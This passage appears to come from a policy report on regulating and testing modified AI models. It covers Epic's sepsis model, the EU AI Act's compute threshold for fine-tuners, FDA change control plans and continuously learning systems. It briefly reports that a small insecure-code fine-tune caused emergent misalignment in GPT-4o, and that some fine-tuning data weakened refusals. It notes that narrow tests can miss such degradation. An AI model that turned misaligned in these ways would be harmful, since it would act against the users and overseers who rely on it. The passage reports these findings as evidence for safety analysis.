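The new model beat the old one at every site, where the old one scored between 0.65 and 0.84. Epic had changed the model type, the sepsis definition and the fine-tuning together, so the study doesn't show how much the fine-tuning helped. Each hospital still has to test the model for itself because alert thresholds differ between sites. A score of 20 would trigger an alert at Michigan but not at the other three. The subgroup audit was more reassuring, since performance varied with how common sepsis was in each group, with no major difference attributable to age, sex, race or ethnicity alone.

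The scores also leave out some patients, because the model is unreliable in the first hour if no blood count is available. At Michigan, this excluded 30% of sepsis cases from the test. According to Epic, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025.

### When a modifier becomes the provider under EU law

The European Union's AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose AI model, normally the company that developed it, to document the model, inform those who build on it, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most powerful models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk, must also test for such risks and reduce them.

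Someone who fine-tunes another company's model becomes its provider only if the change is significant. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), the indicative threshold is that the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. If the modifier can't find out or estimate that amount, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ arithmetic operations for a model with systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ for any other.

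A developer whose changes to a model cross the threshold has to document only those changes and the new training data. If the model being modified has systemic risk, the developer must also assess and reduce that risk. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that most fine-tuning will fall below the threshold. It adds that the guidelines are not legally binding, although the Commission bases its enforcement on them and has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026. *EU AI Act News* (2026), an update from the law firm Mayer Brown, gives 2026 dates for guidelines on the same subject, so a developer should check for a revised text before relying on the threshold figure.

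### Does computation track danger?

Training computation is roughly proportional to the number of weights times the number of tokens, so when a developer fine-tunes all of a model's weights, a third of the original computation corresponds to about a third of the original tokens. For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, the threshold would be about 5 trillion. The 6,000 insecure programs that Betley and colleagues used would total about 3 million tokens at 500 tokens each. That is less than a millionth of the threshold, yet it was enough to cause emergent misalignment in GPT-4o.

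More training on the same data can do more damage, but the content of the data can matter far more. With the same amount of training, the riskiest and safest Dolly examples that Wang and colleagues identified had very different effects on refusals. A rule based on the amount of computation would treat both cases alike. It could also apply to a long, harmless run, such as one that teaches a model a new language.

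The Commission uses computation to judge whether a modifier has in effect made a new model. This rule is defensible because large gains in general ability usually take a lot of computation, and developers can estimate the amount before training begins. A much lower threshold would require thousands of small developers to do a provider's paperwork, even though many of them have changed very little. A threshold based on behaviour would fit the evidence on safety better, but benchmarks currently give conflicting results on whether the same model has become safer, so a developer could choose the one with the most convenient result. Computation is a workable basis for deciding who has to document a model, but staying below the threshold is not evidence that a modified model is safe.

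Other parts of the Act depend on how people use a system. High-risk uses include recruitment and some medical devices, and whoever substantially modifies a high-risk system can become its provider. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from CERRE, a European think tank on regulation, gives the example of a company that uses a general-purpose chat system to rank job applicants. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk system even though it has only written prompts, without changing any weights. A hospital that fine-tunes a chat model could avoid the duties of a model provider but still be responsible for the medical system it builds. The duties for high-risk systems apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for safety components in products such as medical devices.

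### Changes that a regulator approves in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews medical devices before they go on sale, lets manufacturers of AI-enabled devices submit a predetermined change control plan. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan describe three things:

1. the changes the manufacturer intends to make;
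2. how it will develop, validate and introduce them;
3. what effect they are likely to have.

The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. If it authorises both, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without a new submission for each. The current guidance dates from 18 August 2025, according to National Law Review, and follows a December 2024 version. Ropes & Gray (2024), a law firm, says such plans may be particularly useful for devices designed to evolve.

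A plan for a sepsis model might cover yearly retraining on recent records and set a minimum score overall and for each patient group. Such a plan addresses safety more directly than a limit on computation does, because the manufacturer commits to tests before it knows their results. But the plan can only include tests that someone thought of. If those tests measure only diagnostic accuracy, a retrained language model could pass even if its refusals or its advice on other subjects got worse.

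A well-planned update can also cause problems in a different product. CERRE describes a hospital where one system rates patients' risk before surgery, and a second uses that rating to set how readily it raises an alarm afterwards. The first system's vendor recalibrates it under a plan declared in advance, which improves its accuracy for elderly patients. The second system now receives ratings on a scale that nobody validated it for, so its alarms may get worse even though it hasn't changed. Under the AI Act, the update probably doesn't count as a substantial modification of the first system. The hospital may be the only party able to test the two together.

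### Systems that keep learning after release

Some systems keep learning from the cases they handle. If the weights change after every case, no test result describes the current version for long. Testing is easier if the developer collects data continuously but updates the weights in steps, freezing each candidate and testing it before it replaces the last version. With monthly updates and a limit of 1 failure in 1,000, testing every candidate takes at least 36,000 tests a year.

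Even routine updates need the full set of measurements. CERRE gives the example of an employer that regularly retrains a recruitment model on the latest twelve months of applications. The type of data stays the same, but performance may shift between demographic groups. The AI Act makes an exception for some continuous learning, so whether an update triggers a new assessment depends partly on what the provider anticipated in the initial assessment.

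Hospitals can compare two versions of a model by running one silently, so that it scores patients without alerting anyone. After the four health systems switched to Epic's second sepsis model, the first continued to score the same patients this way. Wong, Currey and colleagues would have preferred to test both models silently, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care.

Live alerts can distort the test because they influence what clinicians do. The study counted a patient as having sepsis only if a clinician had ordered both a culture and antibiotics, so an alert that prompts a doctor to order them can produce the label that counts it as correct. Sepsis rates did not change noticeably after the switch, so the effect was probably small here, but Wong, Currey and colleagues describe this kind of drift as a widely recognised problem with no standard solution. The problem would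 be more serious in a system that also retrained on those labels, because the system would learn partly from its own alerts.

Monitoring a model in use can catch failures that testing missed, but rare failures take time to appear. If a failure occurs once in 1,000 cases, staff have to check about 3,000 cases for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. At 100 cases a day, that takes a month, and a system updated monthly would be running a different version by then.
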